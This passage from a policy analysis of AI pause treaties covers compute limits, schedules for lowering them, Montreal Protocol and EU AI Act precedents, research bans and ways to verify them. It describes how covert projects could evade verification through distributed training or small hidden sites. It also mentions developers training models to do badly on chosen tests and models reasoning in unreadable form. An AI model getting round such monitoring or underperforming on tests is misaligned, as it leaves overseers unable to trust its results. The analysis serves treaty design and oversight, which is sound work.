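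Research has also been using more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the FLOP used in the original experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress. But researchers under a strict limit would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test. A limit erodes fastest through ideas that are most useful for models that need little compute, and Barnett worries that many of the ideas found this way would be of that kind.

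### What happens if compute stops growing

In an early 2026 run of the AI Futures Project's model, an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding arrives in 2030 if nothing intervenes. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, that AI arrives in 2039, so the wait from the start of the freeze is about twelve years instead of three.

In the reasoning behind the run, the freeze slows algorithmic progress to about half its usual speed on average, not a quarter. The rest of the delay comes from training runs that no longer get bigger. A treaty with a fixed limit already rules out bigger runs, so only the slower algorithmic progress makes it last longer. Halving the logarithmic rate of progress would reduce it from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold margin would then last 7.7 years instead of 3.9. That is about half the 15 years in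 the most optimistic case.

The delay depends heavily on when the freeze starts. If it starts at the beginning of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in early 2031, only about a year late. A freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep the ones they have, and by 2029 in this scenario they already have almost enough to build the automated coder. The late freeze still slows the next step, from automated coder to superintelligence, which takes four years instead of 16 months. If AI has improved faster since early 2026 than the run assumed, a freeze in 2027 would bring a shorter delay, closer to that of the 2029 freeze.

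To slow algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual rate, a coalition would probably have to cut research compute, not just freeze it. In the project's model, ten times as much compute for experiments makes research 2.5 times as productive. If the same relation holds in reverse, a fourfold slowdown requires a 33-fold cut. Tadepalli's formula, with its exponent of 0.45 on research compute, gives a 22-fold cut. For comparison, Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cut the share of compute spent on capabilities research about fourfold. Both formulas are illustrative, and nobody has tested them on cuts nearly this large.

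### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

These calculations hold the supply of research labor constant, which is becoming less realistic. Forethought argues that once AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, companies could run many times more AI systems doing that work than there are leading human researchers today. Progress might then accelerate even if nobody added chips. Forethought acknowledges that a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments and that training a new model takes months, but it replies that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs need less computing power, so the same chips could do more research every month. If that is right, a freeze might hardly extend the life of a limit.

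The disagreement is largely about whether good ideas can substitute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that staff and compute seemed easy to substitute for each other. But experiments have to get bigger as models do. When the paper measured the number of nearly full-size experiments a company could afford, instead of its total compute, the result reversed, and extra researchers appeared almost useless without extra experiments.

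Neither result is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The 90% estimate for OpenAI would put research compute at nine times training compute in 2024, although the two figures may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu's second model also implies a problem for treaties that limit only the size of training runs. If the largest permitted run is 10^24 FLOP, a company with 10^27 FLOP for research can run a thousand full-size experiments. Researchers trying to get the most out of 10^24 FLOP would then have more full-size experiments than researchers have ever had at the frontier. Limiting total research compute would close this gap.

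AI doesn't yet seem to speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

The best recent evidence from inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found that Anthropic now develops AI about twice as fast as a year ago, AP (2026) reported. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's findings are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that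 a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that counting this growth reduces AI's share to less than half. On that view, much of the acceleration would disappear if research compute stopped growing, which gives a coalition a reason to limit research compute.

During a pause, AI agents doing research would compete with their own experiments for chips. A covert project with a thousand H100s would have to divide them between the two. This makes runaway acceleration less likely at a small hidden site than in a company with a million chips, but efficient models could let the agents run on so few chips that sharing them would not slow the research much.

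### Better chips and scattered training

Better hardware reduces the money and the number of chips needed to break a FLOP limit, though it doesn't change how long the limit lasts, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is the same size on any chip. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the $40 million that pays for 1,000 H100s today would buy the equivalent of nearly 14,000 after ten years. Treaties that count chips in H100-equivalents account for this in how they define their limits, but inspectors looking for a building full of chips would still have a harder job, since fewer, newer chips can do the same work.

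It may be possible to train a dangerous model at a site too small to detect long before one can be trained within the limit. Training with 10^27 FLOP takes about 77,000 H100s a full year. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, 10,000 would be enough after 14 months, and satellites can't reliably spot sites much smaller than that. Better chips would shorten that time.

With distributed training, the chips don't even need to be in one building. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In the earlier example of pods joined by slow links, the exchanges alone would take over six years if they happened after every step, but less than five days if they happened every 500 steps. The method may need some more compute to reach the same result, but a government that wants to hide a project might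 readily accept this.

Decentralized training is particularly troublesome for limits on cluster size. On optimistic assumptions, including no time lost to communication, a hundred owners of 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a week, while one of them alone would need two years. Each cluster would be small enough to escape registration under MIRI's draft, although the training run itself would be illegal. Scher therefore lists decentralized training as research that a treaty might prohibit because it endangers verification, even if it doesn't make models more capable.

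## Lowering the limit over time

A coalition can keep pace with better algorithms by lowering its limit as fast as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If the limit starts at *L*(0) and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the limit after *t* years should be

*L*(*t*) = *L*(0) / *r*^*t*.

Someone has to estimate *r*, though, and two rival governments have to accept the estimate. The limit also can't fall forever, because it would eventually apply to ordinary computers.

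### A worked schedule

MIRI's proposed ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how this threshold would fall if it were lowered in step with sixfold progress a year, and if progress ran at a quarter of that rate (measured logarithmically), the most optimistic case considered earlier.

| Years | Limit, sixfold progress | Time one H100 needs to reach it | Limit, quarter rate | Time one H100 needs to reach it |
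| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 77 years | 10^24 | 77 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 13 years | 6.4 × 10^23 | 49 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2 years | 4.1 × 10^23 | 31 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4 months | 2.6 × 10^23 | 20 years |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4 days | 1.1 × 10^23 | 8 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^16 | Under a minute | 1.1 × 10^22 | 10 months |

With sixfold progress, the limit falls to one H100-year, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, after about 2.4 years. At the slower rate, this takes about 9.8 years. Once the limit is that low, anyone with a single H100 could break the rule within a year.

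This schedule keeps the limit at the same fraction of the computing power a dangerous model needs as on the first day. If that fraction is small, the coalition can wait before making any cuts. Suppose a dangerous model needs a hundred times the initial limit of 10^24 FLOP. If progress cuts that requirement sixfold a year, it will fall to 10^24 FLOP in about 2.6 years. The coalition could keep the limit unchanged until then, and the limit would not reach one H100-year until five years after the start. At the slower rate, the coalition could wait ten years before cutting, and the limit would reach one H100-year after twenty.

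Delaying the first cut uses up the margin, which is risky because algorithmic progress can come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A hundredfold margin would absorb two discoveries of that size but not three. If Gundlach's group is right that the Transformer's advantage is about 350-fold in large training runs, one such discovery could use up the whole margin. The margin is probably better kept as protection against such discoveries than used to delay the first cut, especially since nobody knows how large it is.

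### The other limits have to fall too

MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, partly because that many chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP on optimistic assumptions. If the limit fell sixfold each year, the same chips could reach it in four months after the first year and in under three weeks after the second. To keep that time at two years, the coalition would have to allow fewer than three unmonitored H100s after the first year and less than one after the second. Scher and colleagues mention that the number might have to come down to eight, which would make up for less than five months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate.

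The threshold for monitoring, 10^22 FLOP, may need to be lowered even sooner. Inspectors would allow only methods from an approved list above that threshold, and nobody would check below it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes its numbers as gambles that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build a superintelligence with methods from before the agreement, and that 10^22 isn't enough with methods that someone discovers illegally afterwards. On declared chips, therefore, illegal research could mainly make the lower threshold unsafe, and that threshold is already slightly less than one H100-year.

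The monitoring threshold causes problems whether it stays fixed or falls with the ban. If it stays at 10^22 FLOP while the ban's limit falls sixfold a year, the two meet after 2.6 years, and every run large enough to be monitored is then banned. If it falls at the same rate as the ban's limit, ordinary people soon start to cross it. A gaming computer a tenth as fast as an H100 (a figure chosen for illustration) could perform 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, and the monitoring threshold would fall to that level in about 14 months.

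### Who decides, and on what evidence?

The simplest method is to write the cuts and their dates into the treaty. Nobody then has to measure anything or agree to each cut. But the schedule will be wrong if it is based on the wrong rate of progress. If it is based on sixfold progress a year and the true rate is ninefold, the limit will be 3.4 times too high after three years. If research slows to 2.4-fold a year, the limit will be about 16 times too low after the same period, and the coalition will be banning a lot of harmless work.

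A trigger based on measurements would correct such mistakes. Governments could agree on a set of tests and a reference score, and every six months a technical body would work out how many FLOP a developer now needs to reach that score. If that number had fallen, the limit would fall by the same factor. But these measurements are poor. Ho and colleagues' range ran from no progress to fiftyfold a year, so a government could use it to justify almost any limit it wanted. The treaty would therefore have to settle the method of calculation in advance, including which end of the range to use. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the chosen tests.

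Under MIRI's draft, officials decide whether to change the limits. The technical body proposes changes, and the United States or China can veto them. In an emergency, the body's director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them, which requires the agreement of both the United States and China.

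Thirty days is fast enough, since even sixfold annual progress reduces the compute requirement by only about 14% in that time. But after thirty days, the old limit returns if either government withholds its approval. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes them harder to tighten. The draft keeps the number of vetoes down by giving other countries no vote. It also schedules a general review every three years, in which time sixfold annual progress would reduce the compute requirement 216-fold. Scher and colleagues admit that this schedule may be too slow.

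### Monitored runs as an early signal

The draft allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, which lets the technical body notice progress before it becomes dangerous. The body can demand copies of the model during and after training, test them, and pause the run if the results look worrying. If this year's models match last year's with a third of the compute, the body has grounds to propose a lower limit. Scher and colleagues also propose that it watch for better ways of using old models, such as a new style of prompt that makes an old model much more capable.

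The list of approved methods restricts what inspectors can learn from these runs. Developers may only use methods from before the agreement, so their runs show how much more performance those methods can still yield. Inspectors might also find a new method in the submitted code, which would be evidence of illegal research. But a covert project with a much better algorithm won't submit it, so the progress that inspectors measure is a minimum, and actual progress may be much greater. The technical body could test leaked methods itself in a monitored facility, although it would then be doing some of the research that the treaty bans.

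### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* is the best-known treaty whose members repeatedly tightened its limits. Its first targets were CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original *Article 2*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, freezes each country's consumption at the 1986 level, then lowers the limit to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The current text lowers it to 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and more time for developing countries.

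Governments got there mainly through a procedure called adjustment:

1. Experts assess the science and the available technology.
2. The secretariat circulates a proposed cut at least six months before a meeting.
3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the cut, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
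4. Six months after the official notice, the cut binds every member, including those that voted against it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records one set adopted on December 7, 1995, which took effect eight months later, on August 5, 1996. An earlier set, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, took ten months, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the 1995 cuts took at least 14 months from proposal to effect. That is quick for a treaty with so many members, but if progress reduced the compute requirement sixfold each year, the requirement would fall eightfold in 14 months.

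Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes longer, because it requires a formal amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, but the amendment did not take effect for Canada until January 2019 (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019). A compute treaty should therefore define its coverage broadly from the start, so that later changes only have to alter a number. MIRI's draft does this for chips but not for inference. Its chip definition includes hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be adapted to it.

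The voting rule would be harder to copy, because the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. Under the original Montreal Protocol, the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. The London amendment, as UNEP reproduces it, instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. Weighting votes by compute would effectively give the United States control, because Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. Requiring a majority on each side is closer to something China might accept, but with only one country on each side, both would have a veto.

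### The European Union's unused power

European law already provides for changing a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, which puts extra duties on its developer. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as improvements in algorithms or more efficient hardware.

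The procedure is faster than the Montreal Protocol's. *Article 97* requires the European Commission to consult national experts and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

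The Commission has had this power since August 2024, but the figure in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP. Parliament and the Council had just revised other parts of the law through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). With sixfold progress a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

The Commission hasn't necessarily neglected its duty. The threshold is supposed to identify unusually capable models, so as more developers cross it, "the state of the art" could become an argument for raising it. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as high-impact because of what it can do. A pause treaty could include a similar power for models that turn out to be more dangerous than expected from their training compute. But it would need to specify that its limit depends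 on how dangerous models are, not on the state of the art, and it shouldn't rely on officials using a power just because they have it.

The procedures differ most in what happens when governments can't agree or don't act.

| Procedure | Who can stop a cut | When a cut binds | If they do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's emergency change | The United States or China | At once | The old limit returns after 30 days |
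| Montreal adjustment | Over a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | 8–10 months after the vote in the 1990s examples | The old limit stays |
| Montreal's original 50% cut | Two-thirds of those voting, with two-thirds of total consumption | On a date set 11 years ahead | The cut takes effect |
| EU threshold change, once the Commission adopts it | Parliament or the Council | 3–6 months after notification | The new threshold takes effect |

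The Montreal Protocol's original 50% cut in CFCs is the most useful precedent for a treaty limiting computing power. Countries agreed to the cut in 1987 and required a large majority to cancel it. An AI agreement could similarly schedule cuts that take effect unless Washington and Beijing both agree to stop them, so neither government could block a cut alone.

### Models and chips that were legal before

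A lower limit on training needn't affect models that developers have already trained. Suppose a company legally trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the limit is then cut sixfold each year for two years. The model's training compute is now 32 times the limit, but this doesn't make the model more dangerous. The coalition lowered the limit because newer methods get more out of each FLOP, and the old model doesn't use them.

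The exception is when someone finds a better way to prompt or post-train old models. The coalition might then want to withdraw models it had permitted. MIRI's draft promises that people can keep using existing models, so withdrawing them would probably require an amendment.

Withdrawal could work for models whose developers never released the parameters. The company would stop offering the model and delete it. Nobody could prove that no copy survived, because a model with 100 billion parameters (about 200 gigabytes) fits on a portable drive. But a copy needs chips to run on. If inspectors were already re-running samples of work to check them against a list of approved models, as Cankaya proposes, they could take the withdrawn model off the list. The withdrawal would then be about as reliable as their checks on declared chips, though a few hidden chips could still run a surviving copy.

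This would be expensive, since businesses would have built products on the model. The benefit would also be limited, because a covert project that lost access to the best private models could start from the best model that anyone can download.

Training runs under way when the limit falls present a different problem. If the coalition gives six months' notice, as the Montreal Protocol does, developers have a reason to rush runs through before the deadline. A thousand H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in four weeks, so a company could complete several in that time. Inspectors under MIRI's draft could prevent this by refusing to approve new runs near the old limit. The director-general's power to act immediately would also help.

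Chip owners need some notice, however. If the coalition lowered the number of H100s an owner could keep unmonitored from 16 to 8, everyone with 9 to 16 would have to move them to a monitored facility. They could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI's draft gives owners 120 days for the first round of moves. Inspectors wouldn't know who the newly affected owners were, because the draft doesn't require small clusters to be registered. It asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to track sales of such chips. A coalition that expects to lower its limits should probably register small clusters at the beginning, while their owners still have no reason to hide them.

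### How low can the limit go?

At least three things stop a coalition from lowering the limit indefinitely.

As training a dangerous model takes less compute, the hidden sites that could do it eventually become too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think the rest of the system copes much better with a falling limit. Inspectors monitor declared chips individually, so a lower limit doesn't make any one chip harder to check, although it raises the cost of monitoring because more people own enough chips to break the agreement. But even lowering the limit on declared compute to zero, by cutting the power, wouldn't stop a hidden site. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today and that requirement falls sixfold each year, then 3.7 years from now a site with 100 H100s, which is close to impossible to detect from outside, could train one in a year. At a quarter of that rate of progress, it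 would take about 15 years to reach that point.

As the limit falls, it also applies to more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. No clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so MIRI's draft counts any chips that could train or run AI by their speed. A university laboratory that trains models to read medical scans would need permission fairly early. After 3.7 years of sixfold cuts, someone using a gaming computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could break the ban itself within a year. The technical body can grant exceptions, but someone would have to check that each project was what its owner had declared. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

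Finally, the coalition can't recall what people have already published. Lowering the limit on new training doesn't affect the large models that anyone can already download. Lowering the limit on post-training would help if governments could enforce it, but at sixfold progress that limit falls from 10^23 FLOP to one H100-year in about 14 months. Methods are even harder to withdraw than models. Each leak permanently reduces the compute that a cheat needs, and Plan A's requirement that companies publish almost all their research would give a future cheat many more methods to use.

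### Reducing the number of chips

A coalition can also tighten the agreement by limiting the world's total compute. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, while allowing enough to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

Cutting chip production reduces total computing power slowly, because most of the world's AI chips are new. If each chip lasted exactly five years and total computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year until production stopped, 84% of it would still be running after three years and 60% after four. Sixfold algorithmic progress over the first three years would more than make up for the loss.

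Switching chips off is much faster and would reduce compute for research as well as training. The illustrative formulas given earlier suggest that slowing algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual rate would require cutting research compute 22- to 33-fold, or by 95–97%. A coalition might find it more acceptable to cut only research compute than to make a similar cut across all chips, since customers could keep their AI services, but inspectors would then need to tell research from other work.

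Destroying chips goes further, because their owners can't turn them back on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they think monitoring can work and don't want to lose the benefits of existing AI. That choice looks reasonable for a short agreement with low limits, but less so as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because the same chips could do more damage each year.

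### Would states accept the cuts?

One objection to lowering the limit over time is that each cut is more burdensome than the last. The first cut affects AI companies and some laboratories. Within a few years, the cuts reach universities, small businesses and people with gaming computers. Cheating also becomes easier and more tempting, because building a forbidden model takes fewer chips. A government that accepted the first cut might well refuse a later one, or delay it by repeatedly asking for more studies.

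Supporters of automatic cuts can reply that governments should settle these arguments at the beginning, when the burden is small and neither side knows exactly how it will fare. After that, a government that dislikes a cut can't stop it just by withholding consent. It has to persuade its rival to cancel the cut, or openly break or leave the agreement. The Commission's unchanged threshold is modest evidence that officials may make no changes if each one is left to them.

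The Montreal Protocol supports this reply less than it first appears to. Its automatic 50% cut was never tested, because governments replaced it with faster cuts before 1998. They did so partly because chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs, which made the later cuts cheaper than people had feared. More capable AI has no obvious substitute. Rich countries also helped developing ones pay for the change. Similar funding might persuade reluctant states to accept lower compute limits, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China.

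An automatic cut also can't bind a country that wants to leave. MIRI's draft allows any member to withdraw with 12 months' notice, though it would have to give up its large chip clusters first. A government could also stay in the agreement and quietly stop cooperating with inspectors.

Automatic cuts therefore seem most useful while they still impose a fairly small burden. A treaty could commit both sides to lowering the ban threshold from 10^24 FLOP to about one H100-year, with dates set by measured progress and a minimum cut every year in case the measurements underestimate it. If progress were sixfold a year, this would take a little over two years. If the coalition slowed progress to a quarter of that rate, the same cuts would take nearly ten. Below one H100-year, the rule would apply to individual chips and then to home computers, and governments would probably insist on deciding those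 cuts when the time came.

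## Restricting research to slow algorithmic progress

A coalition has to keep lowering its compute limit because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. If they found fewer, the limit could fall more slowly and would take longer to reach the level of ordinary computers. Some proposals therefore restrict research as well as compute. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they don't think a limit on compute can last without it.

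They also worry about discoveries that draw little on current methods. People learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. If someone found such an algorithm, a dangerous system might need so little compute that no limit would stop it. The draft therefore lets the coalition restrict other kinds of AI research, such as work that imitates the brain, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

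### What MIRI's draft would restrict

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make it much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train AI at scattered sites or to get around the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The chip research matters because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a hidden data center harder to find. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members would have to outlaw the banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The wording is broad to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third.

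Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities, but it is often hard to know beforehand whether it will. The inventors of the Transformer were working on machine translation, which seems like an application the draft would permit. Ordinary software engineering is also hard to classify. Some of the innovations Barnett studied simply made calculations faster, which can help a hospital's imaging software as well as a frontier model.

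Safety research may be the hardest case, because a new design might be easier for researchers to inspect and also learn from less data. A ban broad enough to cover such designs would stop some of the alignment work that the pause is for, while a narrow ban would let companies do capabilities research and call it safety. In a 2026 paper on how states could verify research restrictions, Scher deliberately doesn't say what they should ban. Under the draft, officials would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies and move it when necessary, so much would depend on the officials' judgment.

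### Three kinds of violator and 28 mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own data centers and excellent security. A well-known AI company might break the rules, though such companies are generally law-abiding. Academics or small groups might continue for ideological reasons, but they would probably make slow progress unless they discovered something fundamentally new.

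The paper lists 28 mechanisms for dealing with them. A few, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense but would still give other states some confidence.

| Target | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, espionage, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, pre-registration |
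| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what AI agents work on |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting trade secrets, keeping research-capable AI from spreading |

Paying whistleblowers is among the most promising ways to find a secret government project. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a covert laboratory could report it anonymously and receive money, as well as asylum for their whole family. Such a project wouldn't produce a fine to share, so other states would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues note that this might look like paying people to betray their country.

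Such a tip could lead to a **challenge inspection**. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That is too little time to empty a large data center, but a researcher can wipe a laptop in minutes. The Executive Council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This seems a serious weakness, because those two countries are the best able to run a covert project. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

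**Resident auditors** would work full-time inside AI companies, much as government inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In **automated code review**, an AI would screen all of a company's code, experiment records and research documents, and report to inspectors only that a program contained, for example, a new training algorithm. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and hadn't tricked the AI reviewer.

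**Pre-registration** means that researchers describe a study to the authorities before starting it. This mainly prevents accidental violations, since cheaters won't register illegal experiments. But it also makes it harder for a company that skipped registration to claim that it misunderstood the rules.

Scher also thinks it is especially useful to **check declared training runs for new methods**. A covert project might invent a method on a few hidden chips but need a much larger cluster to train a powerful model with it. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they can refuse any run that uses an unfamiliar method. The project then gains little from its discovery until it has enough hidden chips of its own.

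### How much research would stop?

Scher expects a ban to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw from work that could put someone in prison. Scher warns that the estimate is speculative and depends on whether researchers believe governments will enforce the ban.

Tadepalli's formula, in which the speed of progress scales with research labor to the power of 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much such a reduction would slow progress. The table assumes that progress would otherwise be sixfold a year and that research compute stays the same.

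| Research labor left | Speed of progress | Yearly fall in required compute | Time for the limit to fall from 10^24 FLOP to one H100-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 6-fold | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 28% | 1.7-fold | 8.6 years |
| 1% | 8% | 1.15-fold | About 30 years |

So even an imperfect ban might extend a pause by years, and cutting research compute as well would extend it further. But the formula wrongly treats researchers as interchangeable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous budget to develop a frontier model. One percent of 5,000 is only 50 people, but a government could choose the most capable ones.

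Critics can reasonably say that nobody will catch a small group with a good idea and eight H100s, but such a group can't run the large experiments that would show which of its ideas matter. Sting operations might also make it harder for the group to expand, because its members couldn't be sure that a potential recruit or chip seller wasn't a police officer.

Governments could offer researchers incentives as well as threatening them with penalties. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. A similar program could employ AI researchers, though it would presumably cost more per person.

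### When AI does the research

A ban on research relies heavily on there being few people who can do the research. If AI systems can do it instead, a covert project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. It can copy its AI researchers at almost no cost, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Prison sentences and interviews are then much less useful, though they may still deter the people who run the project.

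Monitoring AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. It would be too intrusive for inspectors to read everything a scientist writes, but they could use software to check everything an AI agent writes for signs of forbidden research. They could also restrict declared chips to approved models. However, users might disguise their work to fool the software, and nobody can yet prove that a model is incapable of research. Neither method works on hidden chips, and a model needs relatively few chips to run.

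Scher also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. For example, an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a certain level on tests of AI research. METR attributes most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's speed of development to AI, so capable models already exist and it is late to start preventing them. Scher doubts that companies could protect these models from a determined government's spies. A coalition that started now would probably have to monitor AI agents from the beginning.

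### Plan A makes research public

The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. Once Plan A allows training to resume, companies would publish their research almost as soon as they did it. Under the project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, training and experiments would take place only in special research data centers. Anyone could ask to see the code, experiment records and AI agents' written reasoning, or rent chips there to experiment on unfinished models. The models' parameters and some of the training data would stay secret.

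To make models harder to steal, everything leaving a research data center would share a connection of about one megabyte per second. A model with 100 billion parameters could still get out in a little over two days if it had the connection to itself. But a thief would have to outbid everyone else for the space and disguise the model in a record that the whole world could read. (The decades that Astral Codex Ten mentions would require a much slower leak or a far larger model.)

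Publishing research is supposed to slow further research by making it less profitable. Many models currently reason in readable text before they answer, which helps people notice when something is wrong. A company might gain an advantage by developing a model that reasons in a form nobody can read. It would have less reason to try if competitors could copy the method immediately. If only government auditors could see the work, the company would keep its advantage and might also have a reason to persuade them that the method was safe.

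Publication would also show governments what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which lets a model pick up new skills after release and would undermine safety tests done beforehand. Experts around the world notice and argue about the results in public. American regulators want to ban continual learning and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban in both countries.

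Publication alone probably wouldn't slow research much, because a company can profit from being first even if others soon copy it, and many scientists like to publish. A podcast host commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation. Another commenter there expected regulators to be too slow and distracted to cut the speed of progress by more than half. At half speed, the compute required would still fall 2.4-fold a year, faster than the 1.7-fold in the table for a ban that left 10% of researchers' effort.

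### What covert projects would learn

The transparency plan compares full publication with two more secretive systems and gives very rough guesses of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak from each. The last column applies these shares, on a logarithmic scale, to a hypothetical case in which algorithms become 100 times as efficient.

| Who can see the research | Share that leaks | Efficiency gained by a covert project |
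| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 67% | 22-fold |
| Researchers and auditors who can come and go | 47% | 9-fold |
| Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site | 14% | 2-fold |

Even full publication wouldn't reveal everything, partly because some progress consists of large datasets that would stay secret. But a covert project that needed 22,000 chips with the old methods would need only 1,000 after a 22-fold gain, compared with about 11,000 after a twofold gain.

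The AI Futures Project accepts these leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If officials could consult only company employees, their advisers would have an obvious conflict of interest. The AI Futures Project also hopes that steering companies toward more compute will limit the damage from leaks. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview about the plan, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the public ones. MIRI can't make this argument, because in a complete halt a covert project would only have to overtake models that had stopped improving.

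A commenter on the AI Futures Project's Alignment Forum post pointed out that publication is irreversible, whereas a coalition can still publish later if secrecy proves to be a mistake. Another worried that new methods might give dangerous capabilities to models people had already downloaded. These seem like strong arguments for restricting research at first, while governments learn how well they can detect covert projects.

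One opponent of publication proposed placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, but both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could secretly use it. Restricting who can see research works better against small groups than against the two governments that enforce the restriction.

### Free inquiry and surveillance

A ban on publishing research restricts speech, and its legal basis in the United States is uncertain. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, and a training algorithm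 has far more peaceful uses than a bomb design.

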